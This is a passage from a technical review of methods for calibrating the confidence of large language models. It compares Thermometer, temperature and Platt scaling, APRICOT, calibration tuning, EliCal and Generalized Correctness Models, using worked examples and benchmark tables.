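Thermometer trained on BIG-bench also reduced calibration error on MMLU, and training on MMLU reduced it on BIG-bench. In both directions, it usually did better than a shared temperature transferred the same way. This is a harder test than leaving out one MMLU subject, because the 57 subjects share a format and style of question.

Other researchers doubt that a temperature fitted on other data is reliable. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that the best temperature on a validation set typically fails to improve calibration on data from another domain. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. Yet the shared temperature in the table more than halved LLaMA's error on subjects it was not fitted to. The most likely reason for the difference is that the shared temperature was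 fitted to 56 subjects, so it reflects how overconfident the model usually is rather than the difficulty of a single dataset.

Thermometer also calibrates better when trained on more tasks. Shen and colleagues trained it on 5, 10, 25 or all 56 of the other MMLU subjects. ECE fell sharply between 5 and 10 subjects, then more slowly, and was still falling at 56. MIT EECS reports that the team hopes to find out how many labelled datasets Thermometer needs, and how varied they must be, for it to work on a new task. Shen expects that with enough tasks it should generalise to any new one. Soumya Ghosh, the paper's senior author, calls that goal aspirational and says "we are not quite there yet", which fits the BIG-bench results better.

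Thermometer also transferred to larger models in the same family. The temperatures it predicted from the features of LLaMA-2-Chat 7B improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions on MMLU, and temperatures predicted from FLAN-T5-XL improved the calibration of two larger models in Google's FLAN family, with 11 and 20 billion parameters. Predicting the temperature requires only the small model's features, which saves computation. The successful transfer suggests that models in one family tend to be overconfident on the same subjects. The experiments did not test transfer between families.

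A developer who can grade a few answers may not need Thermometer. On MMLU, ordinary temperature scaling did better than Thermometer once about 30 labelled questions from the subject were available. Thirty answers are easy to grade for trivia but expensive for medical or legal advice, where an expert has to check each one. A more accurate model probably needs more labelled questions before temperature scaling does better, because a temperature fitted without any errors drives every confidence towards 1. If a model is right 95% of the time, a set of 30 answers has a 21% chance of containing no error. LLaMA-2-Chat 7B made so many mistakes on MMLU that an error-free set was very unlikely.

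### What one temperature per task cannot correct

In a check with two replies, a model that scores "yes" above "no" has confidence above 50% in the answer at every temperature. If its "yes" is right only 40% of the time, it stays overconfident by at least 10 points, whatever single temperature Thermometer predicts.

The problem is often worse, because the same temperature also has to suit the other answers. Suppose a model judges 50 answers correct with 0.90 confidence, but only 40% of them are right. It judges another 50 incorrect, giving each a 0.10 chance of being right, and 10% of them are right. The temperature with the lowest NLL is about 3.5.

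| Reply | Share of answers right | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Before the correction, the ECE is 0.25, and all of the error comes from the "yes" answers. After the correction, the ECE is still 0.25, but the two answers contribute equally to it.

This may not show up in the ECE that Shen and colleagues calculated, which uses the probability of whichever reply the model chose. In the example, both replies would have a confidence of 0.65 after the correction. The model is right for 40% of its "yes" replies and 90% of its "no" replies, or 65% overall, so the ECE would be zero even though every "yes" was far too confident. Top-label ECE is stricter because it measures the error separately for each reply. On MRQA, Thermometer's top-label ECE was 0.093 and its ordinary ECE was 0.065. For temperatures fitted to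 the datasets' own labels, the figures were 0.058 and 0.029. Smaller groups add some noise to top-label ECE, but part of the difference is probably error of the kind in the example.

The standard remedy, Platt scaling, takes the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", rescales it, and adds a constant. Multiplying this difference by 0.41 and subtracting 1.30 would give 0.40 and 0.10 in the example, which is perfectly calibrated. Fitting the constant requires labels, just as fitting a temperature does. A network like Thermometer could in principle be trained to predict the constant for a new task, but Shen and colleagues predicted only a temperature.

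In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six open-weight models decide whether to flag about 1,400 texts as unsafe, roughly half of them harmful. Fitting one temperature per model (2.7 to 9.0) reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of the models' decisions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, flagged 85% of the harmless texts and 92% of the harmful ones, and would do so at any temperature.

Because half of Hu's texts were harmful, slightly more than half of Llama's flags were right, and a temperature could bring its confidence close to that. Harmful posts are much rarer on a real platform. If they made up 10% of posts and Llama's error rates stayed the same, only about 11% of its flags would be right, but no temperature could bring its confidence in a flag below 50%.

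Within a single task with two answer options, Thermometer also leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so it cannot raise AUROC. With three or more options, a temperature can reorder some answers, because the top option's probability depends on its gap to each of the other options. Separate temperatures can raise AUROC when users see answers from several tasks together. If two answers have a confidence of 0.90 and their tasks have temperatures of 3 and 1.2, their confidences become 0.68 and 0.86.

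This last benefit depends on knowing which task each question belongs to. A general chat assistant receives legal, medical and trivial questions in one stream, and an average over all of them would be little better than a shared temperature. Thermometer can avoid this problem by giving each prompt its own temperature. Shen and colleagues found this slightly but consistently worse than a single temperature per task on MMLU, where the tasks are already separated. Even with a temperature for each prompt, the probability assigned to a "yes" answer could not fall below one half.

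### Newer models and later methods

Thermometer needs the target model's last-layer features, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide for their commercial models. It also needs retraining for each model or model family. These requirements help explain why there is little direct evidence of how well it works on newer models.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied an adapted version of Thermometer to LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and to a newer model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Both models repeatedly criticised and revised their own answers to MMLU questions, which tended to make them more overconfident. The researchers compared applying the correction before the revisions, after them, or after every round. According to the abstract, correcting after every round gave the best calibration, but according to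 the introduction, a single correction at the end did. This inconsistency makes the study poor evidence about when to apply Thermometer, though it does show that others could use the method on a reasoning model. The study did not set out to compare Thermometer with other kinds of correction.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* offers an alternative that needs no trained network. It fits a temperature by comparing the model being calibrated with a base model, using only the questions on which both choose the same answer. When they choose differently, the base model's probabilities describe how likely its own answer is to be right, not the other model's. In a yes-or-no check, every such question would push the temperature up without limit.

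The method was tested on the same 57 MMLU subjects as Thermometer, but with newer models. The last column gives results for ordinary temperature scaling using the few labelled questions in each subject's validation set.

| Model | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature from base model | Temperature from a few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
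| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

These results are close to Thermometer's 0.078 on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, but they don't show that the two methods are equally good, since the models differ and much of the remaining error may again be noise. The paper did not test Thermometer on these models. Unlike Thermometer, the base-model method needs no labelled tasks. It also works on free text when combined with a yes-or-no check, although Tan and colleagues describe it as limited to multiple choice. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B from 0.310 to 0.052.

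Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, also use a better-calibrated reference model but don't restrict the correction to a temperature. In their example, a model predicts that an investment will double in value with a probability of 10% in half of all cases and 70% in the other half, which averages 40%. A calibrated reference always predicts 50%. The smallest adjustment that makes the averages match raises the model's predictions to 20% and 80%. If the reference is calibrated, this adjustment is guaranteed to lower the expected Brier score, here by 0.01, and it requires no known outcomes. Because the method can shift probabilities as well as soften them, it could in principle move an overconfident "yes" below one half. On three families of 8-billion-parameter models, it reduced ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks. The guarantee weakens,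 though, as the reference's calibration gets worse.

Jin and colleagues fine-tune the target model itself, using a separate temperature and constant for each token. These are chosen to spread the model's probabilities more widely while it still learns the correct answers. They report better calibration on unfamiliar domains for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method assumes that the model is overconfident, so it could worsen the calibration of an underconfident one. Fine-tuning may also change the model's answers, whereas one of Thermometer's main attractions is that it leaves them unchanged.

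*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) introduces CalibFormer, the closest successor to Thermometer in aiming for one correction that works on any task. CalibFormer is a network with only 0.61 million parameters, and it requires prompts that contain solved examples of the task. For each example, it receives the target model's probabilities and whether the model got the previous example right. It then predicts the chance that the model's next answer is right. It needs no internal features from the target model, so the researchers could train it on three models and use it on four others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Gemini, it reduced average ECE across eight new tasks from 12.2% to 4.5% when the examples were chosen at random.

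Dhar and colleagues left Thermometer out of their comparison because it depends on one model's internal features and is ambiguous when a label has several tokens. Their own method needs labelled examples from the new task, typically about 20, so it does not solve Thermometer's intended problem of calibrating without labels. They also tried training CalibFormer to predict a temperature, as Thermometer does, and got much worse results than when it predicted the confidence directly.

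## Learning from graded answers: APRICOT and calibration tuning

Thermometer predicts one temperature for a whole task, so in a yes-or-no check it cannot change which answers have the highest confidence. Two methods from 2024 instead use graded answers to train a model that estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. APRICOT trains a small text model that takes only the question and answer as input, so it works with any target model that returns text. Calibration tuning needs the target model's weights, because it trains a LoRA adapter on that model to evaluate its own answers.

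### How APRICOT sets its targets

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, introduced APRICOT, short for "auxiliary prediction of confidence targets". It has four steps:

1. The target model answers several thousand questions, and a program grades the answers.
2. A sentence-embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for questions of similar meaning.
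3. A clustering algorithm sorts the questions into groups of at least three.
4. A small language model, DeBERTaV3, reads each question with its answer and learns to predict the target model's accuracy on that question's group.

If $C(i)$ is the group that contains question $i$, and $a_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training target is

$$t_i = \frac{1}{|C(i)|}\sum_{j \in C(i)} a_j$$

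and training minimises the squared difference between $t_i$ and the predicted confidence. One group in the paper contains three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. If the target model gets two of them right, all three answers have a target of 0.67. Without groups, the targets would be 1, 1 and 0.

The group's accuracy is a less noisy target than a single grade. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right on each of the three questions. A single grade, which is either 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with 0.26 for the average of three grades. A small model trained on a few thousand examples is therefore less likely to memorise noise when its targets are group accuracies.

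The disadvantage is that right and wrong answers in the same group have the same target. Suppose DeBERTaV3 could distinguish an answer that is certainly right from the other two in its group, which each have a 50% chance of being right. The expected target for the certain answer is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.67, so training pushes its confidence towards 0.67 when it should be 1. Targets of 0 and 1 don't have this bias, because squared error on individual grades is the Brier score.

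### APRICOT's results

Ulmer and colleagues tested APRICOT on two target models, the open-weight Vicuna 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The questions came from TriviaQA and from CoQA, in which the model reads a passage and answers questions about it. Each dataset supplied 12,000 training and 1,500 test questions. The table compares Brier scores. The "constant" column gives the score for always stating the target model's accuracy as the confidence, and the last column gives the AUROC of APRICOT with group targets.

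| Target model and questions | Accuracy | Constant | Stated percentage | APRICOT, 0 or 1 targets | APRICOT, group targets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 58% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 44% | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 85% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 55% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

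APRICOT was clearly better than a constant in three of the four cases, and only slightly better on GPT-3.5's trivia answers. In some cases the paper reports lower ECEs for stated confidence than for APRICOT, but several of those figures cannot be right. For example, Vicuna's verbal ratings on CoQA have an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.45, but confidences with no calibration error cannot have a Brier score much above 0.25.

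Group targets also reduced APRICOT's own ECE, from between 0.13 and 0.16 to between 0.02 and 0.09. The comparison is not quite fair, because the version with 0 or 1 targets used a loss that gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. GPT-3.5 got 85% of the trivia questions right, but a predictor that could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones would minimise this loss by giving every answer a confidence of 50%. The smoother targets probably do help, though, because they also reduced the ECE on CoQA, from 0.16 to 0.04 for Vicuna and from 0.13 to 0.02 for GPT-3.5. Right and wrong answers were almost balanced on that dataset, so the weighting made little difference.

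In another experiment, the predictor saw only the question, without the answer. AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on Vicuna's trivia answers and from 0.82 to 0.70 on its CoQA answers. For GPT-3.5 on trivia, it barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71. There, APRICOT had learned which questions GPT-3.5 tends to get wrong and almost nothing about individual answers. That knowledge may be useless on other topics or for another model. Ulmer and colleagues warn that APRICOT may be unreliable on data unlike its training questions, but they did not test this.

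### Agreement between models, loss functions and prompts

In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested text-only predictors much more widely. They used 12 open-weight target models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, four question-answering datasets and four prompt styles: a plain question, a request for step-by-step reasoning, a request for an answer with a probability, and a prompt with six solved examples. A language model graded the answers. For each combination, they trained a predictor based on BERT, a text model with 110 million parameters, on about 2,000 graded answers (1,040 for the smallest dataset, WikiQA).

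The basic version, Calib-1, takes a question and one model's answer as input. Calib-n takes the answers of several models to the same question, either the seven small ones or the five large ones, and gives a confidence for each. If six models give the same answer and one gives a different answer, the predictor can use that as evidence against the different one. Xia and colleagues counted how often each method had the best result across all combinations and four measures of confidence, and found that no method was best in every case.

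The choice of loss function had the clearest effect. Focal loss won 930 comparisons, NLL won 553, and a loss that rewards only the correct ranking of answers won 135. Focal loss multiplies the NLL of each answer by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to the correct grade, so answers the predictor already judges well contribute little to the loss.

Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, so its success is surprising. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, the expected focal loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.69. A predictor that minimised it perfectly would be badly underconfident on the answers most likely to be right. But a network trained for several rounds on 2,000 examples tends to become overconfident, and focal loss probably offsets this. Calib-1 with focal loss did best where the target model was right less than half the time and few confidences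 needed to be high, which fits this explanation. Where accuracy was above 70%, the target model's own token probabilities, rescaled with Platt scaling, did best.

Agreement between models helped under NLL, where Calib-n won 202 comparisons and Calib-1 won 75. Under focal loss, Calib-1 was slightly ahead, with 216 wins to 194. Calib-n also requires every model in the group to answer every question, although all the models can share one predictor. Comparing the target model's answer with only one other model's takes less computation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which this comparison added useful information, even when the second model was weaker.

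Prompts with solved examples had 546 wins, more than twice as many as any other style. This count is harder to interpret because the prompt changes the answers as well as the confidence. The examples made most target models more accurate, which can lower the Brier score by itself.

A win also does not measure the size of the difference. On Llama 3.1 70B's answers to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the Brier score with solved examples in the prompt was 0.234 for APRICOT, 0.221 for Calib-1 with NLL and 0.216 for Calib-1 with focal loss. The model's own token probabilities scored 0.266, so using any of these predictors made more difference than choosing between them.

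### What happens on a dataset left out of training

Xia and colleagues also trained predictors on three of the datasets and tested them on the fourth. The table gives results for Calib-1 with focal loss on Llama 3.1 70B's answers.

| Test questions | ECE, trained on the same dataset | ECE, trained on the other three | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science exams | 0.023 | 0.057 | 0.738 | 0.707 |
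| TriviaQA | 0.042 | 0.097 | 0.708 | 0.733 |
| Natural Questions | 0.074 | 0.149 | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| WikiQA | 0.073 | 0.250 | 0.574 | 0.628 |

They conclude that performance drops without "catastrophic degradation". That fits AUROC, which rose on two datasets and fell slightly on the other two, but not ECE, which at least doubled on all four. On WikiQA the Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 that comes from always stating 50% confidence. Calib-n with NLL did better on SciQ, where its ECE fell from 0.038 to 0.018, but on WikiQA its ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.311.

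The predictor could still rank answers on a new dataset, but its confidences were too high or too low overall. A developer could use the ranking to choose which answers to check first, but would need some graded answers from the new dataset to calibrate the confidences.

### A retest on GPT-4.1

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tests APRICOT on three sizes of GPT-4.1 and four question sets. Its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.54, which is no better than chance. On science questions answered by the largest model, its ECE was 0.966, which means the predictor gave almost no confidence to answers that were nearly always right. A predictor that had learned only the model's average accuracy would have had an ECE close to zero, so the training must have failed.

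Mbacke and colleagues used the default settings in APRICOT's published code, whereas Ulmer and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for each model and dataset. Mbacke and colleagues call the comparison fair because their method needs no tuning, but its settings are also chosen by cross-validation for each task. The retest is good evidence that APRICOT can fail without tuning, but provides little evidence about whether text-only predictors work on newer models.

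Their alternative keeps APRICOT's idea of learning from similar questions but replaces the text model with a simple classifier. For each new question, a program finds the 20 most similar graded questions. The classifier, a logistic regression or a random forest, receives the grades of the answers to those questions, each question's similarity to the new one, and confidence scores from existing methods, such as agreement among 20 extra samples. Its AUROC was 1 to 7 points higher than that of the best existing score in 11 of 12 cases, and its ECE never exceeded 0.04.

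A version that needed less compute drew no extra samples and used only the model's own rating of its answer and its record on similar questions. This raised AUROC by about 1.5 points on average over the rating alone, so for these models the record on similar questions added only a little.

### Calibration tuning

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, train the target model itself to judge its answers. They collected about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets and compared three ways of learning from them:

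- **Probe.** A small neural network reads the target model's last-layer features after the model has processed the question and the answer. The target model does not change.
- **LoRA.** The same network reads the features, but training also adjusts a LoRA adapter, so the features can change to suit the task.
- **LoRA + Prompt.** The prompt asks "Is the answer correct?" and offers two replies, "i" for no and "ii" for yes. Training adjusts the adapter until the probability of "ii" matches the grades.

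LoRA + Prompt adds training to the self-check. The program switches the adapter on only for the check, so the original model still writes the answer and accuracy stays the same. Training also penalizes changes to the probabilities the model gives the answer's own tokens. On average across six models, this penalty reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% and raised AUROC from 70.2% to 71.6%. A temperature fitted on 2,000 held-out answers then adjusts the result.

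The six models were LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and a chat version. Kapoor and colleagues tested them on the usual multiple-choice MMLU and on an open-ended version, for which they removed the options and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade the free-text answers. The probe alone beat prompting methods on multiple choice, but good performance on open-ended answers required both the adapter and the prompt. Agreement among ten samples was well calibrated on open-ended MMLU but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence separated them better but was poorly calibrated, even after temperature scaling.

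Miao and Ungar found an accuracy signal using a linear probe that predicted a model's average accuracy on a question. Kapoor and colleagues' probe had to judge a single answer and was tested on questions from other datasets. The two results are compatible if a model's unchanged features contain a good deal of information about how hard a question is but less about whether a single free-text answer is right.

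Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods on open-ended MMLU, and was nearly as useful as training on 20,000. More answers continued to help, with smaller gains after about 5,000. Ordinary temperature scaling needed far fewer labelled questions, about 30, to overtake Thermometer, but it has only one number to fit.

On five MMLU subjects, accuracy based on GPT-3.5 Turbo's grades differed from accuracy based on human grades by 8.7 points on average, and by 14.8 points on anatomy and elementary mathematics. A grading error of that size is close to the 10.8% ECE that remained after training, so better grading might improve calibration as much as a better training method would.

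### Transfer to other subjects, formats and tasks

The training data contained almost no social science, yet the adapter with the prompt did about as well on MMLU's social-science subjects as on the rest. It also transferred between question formats. An adapter trained on multiple-choice questions did almost as well on open-ended questions as an adapter trained on open-ended ones, and better than a probe trained on open-ended ones. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions transferred poorly to open-ended ones.

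Programming was a harder test because none of the 16 datasets contained code. Kapoor and colleagues had three models solve 62 easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, and ran each program against test cases.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained check | ECE, after tuning | AUROC, untrained check | AUROC, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
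| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |

Tuning improved the ranking for all three models, but it improved calibration for only one. The samples are small, and LLaMA-2 7B solved just two problems, so its AUROC is very uncertain. Still, the ability to rank answers transferred better than the level of confidence, as Xia and colleagues also found with text-only predictors on datasets left out of training.

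Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the adapter learns by replacing the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the questions and grades. The grades were then unrelated to the text of the answers, so an adapter trained on this data could learn only which questions the model tends to miss. It did about as well as the probe and much worse than the adapter trained on the real answers. Recognising hard questions therefore explains part of the adapter's performance, as it does for APRICOT, but the adapter also learns to assess the answer.

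### Judging another model's answers

Kapoor and colleagues found that a tuned Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers with a higher AUROC than a tuned LLaMA-2 7B did. If LLaMA-2 7B had special knowledge of its own answers, it should have judged them better than Mistral 7B. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing from inside the target model, did as well as the probe on the target model's features.

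One strong open-weight model could therefore judge the answers of a commercial model whose weights are unavailable, provided the developer has some graded answers from the commercial model. Calibration tuning would then need little more access to the commercial model than APRICOT does, since both would use only its text. The tuned judge would be far larger than DeBERTaV3 and could use its own knowledge of the subject. However, the experiment compared only two models of similar size, and it reported how well the confidence scores ranked answers, not how well calibrated they were.

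Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, found that a much simpler predictor can transfer between models. They rewrote each prompt in several ways, for example by paraphrasing it or reordering its sentences, and measured how much the answers varied. A logistic regression turned these measurements into a confidence, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.95 on four datasets. A regression fitted to one model's answers also worked on the other two models they tested, as long as the questions came from the same dataset. Transfer is easier than with APRICOT because this method measures the variation afresh on each new model, but doing so requires several extra generations for every question.

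### Training with fewer graded answers

Later work needs fewer graded answers because it trains first on agreement among a model's own samples, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes EliCal, which trains a LoRA adapter in two stages. The adapter first learns to predict, from the question alone, how often 20 sampled answers would agree with the model's main answer. It then learns from 1,000 questions with known answers to predict the share of samples that are correct.

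With those 1,000 questions, EliCal performed about 98% as well as training on all 560,000 questions with known answers. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, it also did better than an adapter trained only on correctness. EliCal reduces grading but requires more computation, because its first stage still used all 560,000 questions and sampled 20 answers to each, more than 11 million in total.

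Like APRICOT, EliCal uses graded targets in its second stage. It averages over repeated answers to one question, while APRICOT averages over single answers to similar questions, so EliCal does not depend on similar questions being equally hard. However, EliCal gives its confidence before the model answers, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same confidence. This suits a system that must decide whether to answer at all or search for documents first, but it cannot help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer.

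A model can also be trained using only the agreement among its sampled answers. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to state confidences that matched the consistency of its own samples. Calibration and discrimination improved on new questions from the training domains, and the benefit extended to TruthfulQA and to medical and legal questions. Because this training uses no grades, it cannot correct overconfidence in a model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

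### Costs and retraining

The table compares what the main methods need.

| Method | Access to the target model | Graded data in the main tests | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | Text only | 12,000 answers per dataset | One run of a small text model |
| Calib-1 | Text only | About 2,000 answers per dataset | One run of a small text model |
| Calibration tuning | Weights, unless another model is the judge | 20,000 answers from 16 datasets; 1,000 nearly as good | One more run of a full-size model |
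| EliCal | Weights | 1,000 questions, after training on agreement | One run of the model on the question |

APRICOT takes the least compute to train and run. Calibration tuning took one to three GPU-days per model, which is modest for a company that already runs its own models. Its main advantage is that a single set of graded answers, drawn from many datasets, also worked for subjects and formats outside that set, while APRICOT trained a separate predictor for each dataset.

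All of these methods can fail when the target model changes. An adapter fits one set of weights, so a new version of the model needs a new adapter. A text-only predictor will still run, but it may have learned which questions the old model tended to get wrong. If the old model was right 58% of the time and the new one is right 85% of the time, the predictor's confidence estimates could stay far too low without any visible error. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) addresses this by training one predictor on the records of many models. A developer who keeps an old predictor should at least grade a sample of the new model's answers. With 300 graded answers, the measured accuracy is usually within about five percentage points of the true figure, which is close enough to detect a 27-point change.

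## One predictor for many models: the Generalized Correctness Model

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, presented at ICML 2026, Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained a single predictor on the graded answers of eight models and applied it to other models. This approach would work poorly if every model had information about its own accuracy that no outside predictor could recover, so they tested for such information first.

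### Whether a model predicts its own results best

The main test used two open-weight models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B. Both answered MMLU questions in free text, and a judge model with the answer key graded the responses. Each model was then fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter in two separate runs, once to predict its own grades and once to predict the other model's. Each run used about 10,000 graded answers for training and 3,500 for testing.

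In the table, accuracy is the share of the predictor's yes-or-no verdicts that matched the grades.

| Target | Predictor | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
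| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

A predictor that sees the answer can solve the question itself and compare the two answers. This gives the more knowledgeable model an advantage, regardless of which model wrote the answer. Qwen was right on 83.5% of MMLU questions and Llama on 78.3%, and Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did. When the answer is hidden, the predictor has to estimate whether the target model will get the question right. Greater knowledge then helps far less, and any private information the target has about its own ability should be easier to detect. Llama still predicted its own results no better than Qwen predicted them, with 77.6% accuracy against 78.2%.

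Those two accuracies are a weak test, because a predictor that always replied "yes" would have scored about 78.3%. The AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.753 are better evidence. Qwen beat Llama by 0.031 at predicting Qwen's results, but it was also better at predicting Llama's. Averaging over the two targets removes that difference in skill and leaves an AUROC of 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model. The same calculation on two pairs of smaller models in the paper also favours self-prediction, by 0.009 and 0.005. Each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, so these results show no clear advantage for self-prediction, though a very small one is possible.

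With the answer shown, self-prediction was worse on average, at 0.813 against 0.830. A model may well repeat its own mistake when it checks the answer, while a different model is more likely to detect it.

Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models judge one another's answers without training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models. It did worst on its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.819 to 0.844 on the other models' answers. Gemma 3 4B judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.587, while Qwen3-8B judged them with 0.822.

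### Training on eight models' answers

The Generalized Correctness Model is Qwen3-8B with a LoRA adapter, trained on the combined graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The prompt contains the target model's name, the question and the response, and the predictor replies "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the response is correct. As in calibration tuning, training raises the probability of the reply that matches the grade. The predictor takes only text as input, so it needs no access to the target model's weights.

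The table gives results on MMLU answers from two of the eight models.

| Source of confidence | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, Gemma 3 27B | AUROC, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), untrained | 0.219 | 0.807 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-32B, shown five similar graded answers | 0.103 | 0.862 | 0.119 | 0.796 |
| Predictor trained on that model alone | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
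| General predictor | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

Training on graded answers accounts for nearly all the improvement in calibration, whether the answers come from one model or eight. Pooling the models' answers improves how well the predictor ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Mean AUROC across all eight targets rose from 0.825 for the single-model predictors to 0.866 for the general one, while mean ECE fell only slightly, from 0.026 to 0.024.

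The general predictor also had about eight times as many training examples as each single-model predictor. When Xiao and colleagues kept training the single-model predictor for Llama 3.1 8B until its validation loss stopped falling, its AUROC reached 0.894, slightly above the general predictor's 0.890. Longer training raised the general predictor to 0.912. Pooling still helps, but its advantage shrinks from 0.033 to 0.018 once both predictors have been trained for as long as is useful.

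It is unclear which model's P(True) the first row shows. According to the paper's appendix, the Llama figure of 0.807 comes from Llama 3.1 8B itself. But in the test of untrained judges, Llama's AUROC on its own answers was only 0.717, while Qwen3-8B's on the same answers was 0.819, much closer to the figure in the table. If the row shows Qwen3-8B's P(True), comparing it with the general predictor measures what training added to the same model, and the predictor's lead over Llama's own P(True) would be larger than the table shows.

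The low calibration errors also depended on batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. For a model predicting whether Qwen2.5-7B's answers were correct, ECE was 0.025 with a batch size of 16, 0.146 with 1 and 0.102 with 128. A developer who uses the method with a different batch size should check the calibration again.

The method in the second row of the table needs no training. It finds the five most similar questions in the target's record and puts them in the prompt with the target's answers and their grades. This helped Qwen3-32B but not Qwen3-8B. It also takes about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.125 for the general predictor.

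### What the question, the answer and the wording contribute

Xiao and colleagues trained versions of the predictors with parts of the input removed to find out what the predictors rely on. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's answers.

| Input | Predictor trained on Llama alone | General predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
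| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The general predictor gets most of its performance from the question. Adding the chosen letter lets it compare the answer with its own knowledge, which raises AUROC by 0.071. Adding the full response raises it by another 0.038. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a bare "4". But the full response also contains the model's working, which a predictor can check for errors, so phrasing does not explain the whole gain.

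The general predictor was already 0.046 ahead with the question alone. Different models get many of the same questions wrong, so the mistakes of seven other models help predict Llama's. The paper also argues that the ability to use knowledge to check an answer carries over between models, because adding the chosen letter raised accuracy by 7 points for the general predictor and 4 for the single-model one. The AUROCs do not support this, since adding the letter raised the single-model predictor's AUROC by 0.075 and the general predictor's by slightly less.

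The target's name mattered little for ranking. Removing it lowered the score of the version given the question and letter from 0.852 to 0.847. This is encouraging for use on new models, whose names carry no information for the predictor.

### Transfer to new models and new datasets

The general predictor was trained without any answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. On Phi-3-mini's MMLU answers, it had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.876, better than the 0.026 and 0.853 of a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. On Qwen3-32B's answers, it did about as well as a predictor trained on that model's own answers.

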